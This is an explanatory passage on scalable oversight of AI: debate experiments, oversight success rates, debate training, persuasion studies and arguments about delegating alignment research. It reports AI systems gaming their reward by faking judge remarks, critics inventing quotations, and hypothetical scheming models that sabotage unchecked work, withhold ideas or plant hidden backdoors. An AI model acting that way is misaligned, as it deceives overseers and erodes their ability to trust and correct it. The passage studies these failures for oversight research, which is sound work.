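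More capable models judged debates better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because each debate has a debater on both sides. They consider this pattern promising for oversight. It held on three of four question sets, but on the fourth, more capable judges did little better.

An overseer can also work in stages. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply: three stages that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together 73% of the time. For a total difference of 400 points in general rating, with the best number of stages, Engels and colleagues estimate these rates of success:

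| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate ranks first largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The judge's 51.7% accuracy is less than two percentage points above chance. The estimates generally fall further as the difference grows, and for debate they level off at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

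These figures are extrapolations from models of 2025 and earlier, and the opponents were instructed to play a part. They still show why a small benefit from debate between similar models may not carry over to a much stronger system.

### Training the debaters

The earlier trials had finished models argue. The original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning, which gives them a reason to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The Flash model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If it accepted the solution in six of them, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

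Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Preventing the collapse in accuracy matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without known answers would not know when to stop training.

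The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be fair made no difference. In one version, the instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned rewards.

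When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their critics weren't trained to win debates and mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing faults. A single critique may therefore be enough only while the critic is fairly honest.

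Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch of training examples went to the critic.

### Persuasion and truth

If the more persuasive side wins a debate whether or not it is right, better debaters will not produce better verdicts. The revised version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with champion debaters and canvassers, gives reasons to worry about this. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could hardly tell the two apart, as their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

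The effects shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but this does little to help an overseer, because the overseer's verdict takes effect immediately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own view, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were harder to argue for only when people were already confident of the truth. An overseer who needs help usually has little confidence in their own view. Truth also had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones.

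In both studies one side argued and nobody replied, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. Khan and colleagues compared consultancy and debate directly. They made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. This is the best evidence that persuasive skill can help judges reach the right answer when each side faces an opponent. However, a program verified the quotations in this test, so neither side could win by inventing evidence.

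The evidence is weaker when judges have no such tool. Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges, all copies of one model, discuss a debate after reading it. In groups of three, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In groups of different models, lone judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

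Word limits may also make the trials easier for judges than real use. An AI system in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words. A judge can examine a few claims at that length, but some true answers take longer to defend, and a false argument with hundreds of steps would not fit, so the trials barely test obfuscated arguments.

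In the trials by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, people judged debaters that had not trained against them. The critics that learned to bluff had trained against a language model judge, so these experiments don't show whether people would have caught the bluffs.

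## Checking work that people could not have done themselves

In most debate experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the judge's mistakes. AI developers also want help with questions that nobody has answered, including questions in alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If people can judge such work, AI systems could do most of it, even the parts that no person could have done.

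### The argument for delegating alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes a plan in which AI systems gradually take over the research while people spend more of their time reviewing it. Leike defended the plan later that year in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

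1. Alignment research takes much less effort to evaluate than to produce.
2. People with AI assistance can evaluate it accurately enough to reject dangerous mistakes.
3. Some AI systems will be good enough to do the research without being too dangerous to use for it.
4. AI systems can therefore do most of the research under human review.

Leike's evidence mostly concerns effort. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. For NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. If everyone's time costs the same, the ratio of reviewing cost to writing cost is about 0.012. Yet the conference's committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper, and on 94% of decisions to accept the most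 highly rated ones.

Agreement is a weak measure of accuracy because both committees can make the same mistake. A high agreement rate can also be less impressive than it sounds. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and at 77% agreement each would still reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Leike acknowledges that success at judging conference papers doesn't prove that people can judge alignment research.

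Leike supports the claim about accuracy with an experiment in which critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. The OpenAI plan warns that such assistance could also amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous. Leike hopes to reduce that danger by using a fairly narrow system without internet access or lasting memory.

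Leike also describes cases where the argument could fail. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers may also have to approve code before anyone can safely run it. In that case, rewriting the code from scratch could take less work than finding a flaw in it.

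In a forum discussion of the plan, Leike said that reviewers can reject many good proposals, because an AI system can generate more, but must almost never accept a bad one. In the screening formula, t can be low if f is close to zero. Leike doubted that people could meet this standard by themselves and hoped that AI assistance would enable them to.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has similarly argued in online discussions that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. He says that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that testing a new chip is far easier than designing it. He places alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where good work is easy to recognise, and fields that depend on complicated judgments.

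Christiano also thought delegation could fail, for example because people might find it hard to tell what counts as progress. Doing alignment research themselves would teach them what to look for, so he considered people doing this research themselves about as important as preparing AI systems to do it.

### What buyers don't know to check

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, objects that people are bad at delegating even ordinary work. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any one of the things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

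A desk and chair can put the user's neck at an awkward angle, for example. The user adjusts without thinking, feels sore hours later and may never connect the pain with the furniture. A buyer can easily check that a chair holds a person's weight, but has to know about neck angles to check for this problem.

Portable air conditioners are another of his examples. A model with a single hose blows hot air out of the room, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Suppose the machine takes in room air at 70°F and expels it at 130°F while the air outside is at 100°F. Each unit of expelled air carries away 60 degrees' worth of heat and its replacement brings back 30, so half of the cooling is lost. A buyer who feels the cold air may not realise this. In a long debate between Wentworth and Christiano about the example, one estimate put the typical loss at 25–30% compared with a two-hose model.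 An energy rating can inform buyers who know nothing about air flow, but only if it accounts for the leak, and whether it did was also disputed.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to contracted code. A client who receives a large piece of software wants to know whether it does what they need and has no security holes. Formal verification helps only if the client can state those requirements exactly, which Wentworth thinks usually takes at least as much work as writing the code. The seL4 project is a counterexample, since its specification took much less work than its code, but that doesn't help a client who doesn't know what to require.

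The outcome also doesn't always show whose work was bad. In another of his examples, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made a connector can't tell whether that connector caused the failure.

Wentworth argues that, for AI systems, a single property can block delegation if it is both necessary for survival and hard to verify. He thinks outsourcing most alignment work has some chance of success but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

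### Replies to the outsourcing objection

Several readers replied that Wentworth had shown only that verification is hard, and that it could still be easier than generation. Someone who can't spot the flaws in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. This reply defends the premise about effort well, and it matters if the alternative is for people to do the research themselves. But an overseer can also decline to use a proposal, and if a hidden flaw could be catastrophic, the greater difficulty of producing a better proposal does little to justify using this one.

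Leike's main reply is that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, they cannot evaluate those written by humans either. A researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked, so every AI developer would have to find one independently. The difficulty would then affect alignment research in general, not just research delegated to AI.

However, the author's motives affect how much checking a proposal needs. A human researcher who wants to solve the problem will mostly make honest mistakes, though even these can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval also pushes it towards producing work that merely looks right, as happened with the models that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

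Participants in the forum discussion tried to estimate the size of this problem by counting possible proposals. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works. Selecting more strictly for what the reviewer likes would not improve those odds unless the reviewer's standards also improved.

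Christiano replied that the same counting argument would imply that human researchers fail, since they also write proposals that have to look promising. Wentworth answered that people can rely on knowing how they reached a conclusion, while an AI system's reasoning may be very different from the explanation it gives. Both points weaken the counting argument as a prediction, because neither researchers nor AI systems pick documents at random. The chance that a document is correct depends on how much the process that writes it favours correct ones.

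Christiano also thinks the answer depends on how thorough the review is. If reviewers have only a short time, misleading them is easier than doing good work. If they have a long time and help from well-informed critics, he expects good work to become the easier way to gain approval. The debate experiments provide some evidence that critics help.

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has since argued in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can learn from failures and improve their safeguards step by step as they release new models. Each review can then be less demanding, provided that mistakes become visible and are not catastrophic.

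### Which alignment research people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to judge than Wentworth's examples suggest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it.

| Type of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a measured score improves | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
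| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether audits can detect a model's hidden objectives |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Assessing a safety strategy that nobody can test yet |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or mathematics, because scientists have a good record of judging it. Alignment researchers can also run experiments on AI models much faster than biologists can on living things. He is more worried about conceptual research. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good, but they agree much less often on the answers.

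He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. One experiment would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reach those results with the system's help. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helped people find them. These experiments would measure false acceptance where the answers are known, but the rates might not carry over to conceptual questions about alignment.

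Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss ones the programmer hid deliberately. If the manager has good reason to think the programmer is honest, the same review is much stronger evidence that the code is sound. Evidence that an AI system is honest could come from its behaviour on tasks that people can check, or from studying its internal workings.

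Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1 and see whether its answers are still good at level 2. Success would be some evidence that they could trust it at level 3. The method fails if the model is scheming, meaning that it hides its aims to gain power. Such a model could answer honestly wherever people can check and sabotage its work elsewhere. It could also withhold its best ideas, which people would not discover by reviewing the work it submits.

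The stakes are often higher than in other AI research. If a reviewer approves a bad idea for making a model more capable, the training run may fail and the developer can try again. If a reviewer approves a mistaken argument that a powerful system is safe, the developer may not get another chance. Even if all the evidence for that argument comes from experiments, someone has to decide whether together they justify the conclusion, which Carlsmith considers partly conceptual work.

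### An economic model of the limit on checking

Catalini and colleagues ask what happens when employers have to pay for both the work and the checking. Their model uses two costs:

automation cost = task difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

verification cost = wage × time until feedback / experience.

Knowledge includes public information and a company's own data. An employer automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and has a person verify the output only if verification costs less than a set budget.

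In an invented example with arbitrary units, a task has a difficulty of 6,000, and the wage and the verification budget are each $100. At first, computing power is 10 and knowledge is 2, so automation costs 6,000 / (10 × 2) = $300. Feedback takes four hours and experience is 5, so verification costs 100 × 4 / 5 = $80.

| Change | Automation cost | Verification cost | Employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
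| Starting point | $300 | $80 | A person does the task |
| Computing power rises to 200 and knowledge to 3 | $10 | $80 | AI does the task and a person checks it |
| Experience then falls to 3 | $10 | $133 | AI does the task and nobody checks it |
| Feedback then takes two hours | $10 | $67 | AI does the task and a person checks it |

In a simplified version of the model, people gain experience in proportion to the share of their time they spend practising, and lose a fixed fraction of their experience each year. If they practise half the time and lose 10% a year, their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI takes over routine tasks and cuts practice to 30% of their time, it settles at 3. Spending another 20% of their time on simulated tasks would restore it to 5.

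Experts who stay in work face a related problem, because their corrections become training data that makes it cheaper to automate the tasks they check.

The employer also has less reason to pay for checks if most of the harm from mistakes falls on customers or the public. MIT Sloan notes in a summary of the paper that AI systems can already produce more code than people can realistically review, and that companies often release it anyway.

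The most doubtful assumption is that human capacity will continue to limit verification. Catalini and colleagues let employers use AI verifiers, whose cost falls as computing power grows. But they assume that these verifiers share so many blind spots with the systems they check that relying on them greatly speeds up the loss of alignment. The paper doesn't measure the size of this effect. Kong and colleagues' experiment supports the general concern about shared blind spots, because repeated judgments by the same model shared most of their errors. The concern doesn't apply to Lean's kernel, which follows fixed rules.

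People can also oversee more work than they can read. If reviewers thoroughly check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, whether the system has produced 100,000 outputs or 10 million. The number of reviews therefore doesn't have to grow with the volume of work unless rare errors are unacceptable. An error rate of 0.3% still allows 30,000 mistakes in 10 million outputs, and one of them could be catastrophic. Sampling also fails if the reviewers can't recognise errors.

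Human capacity is therefore most likely to remain the limit where a person has to judge every important output and no reliable program can. This is the general case in the model, although the share of such work depends on how verification tools improve.
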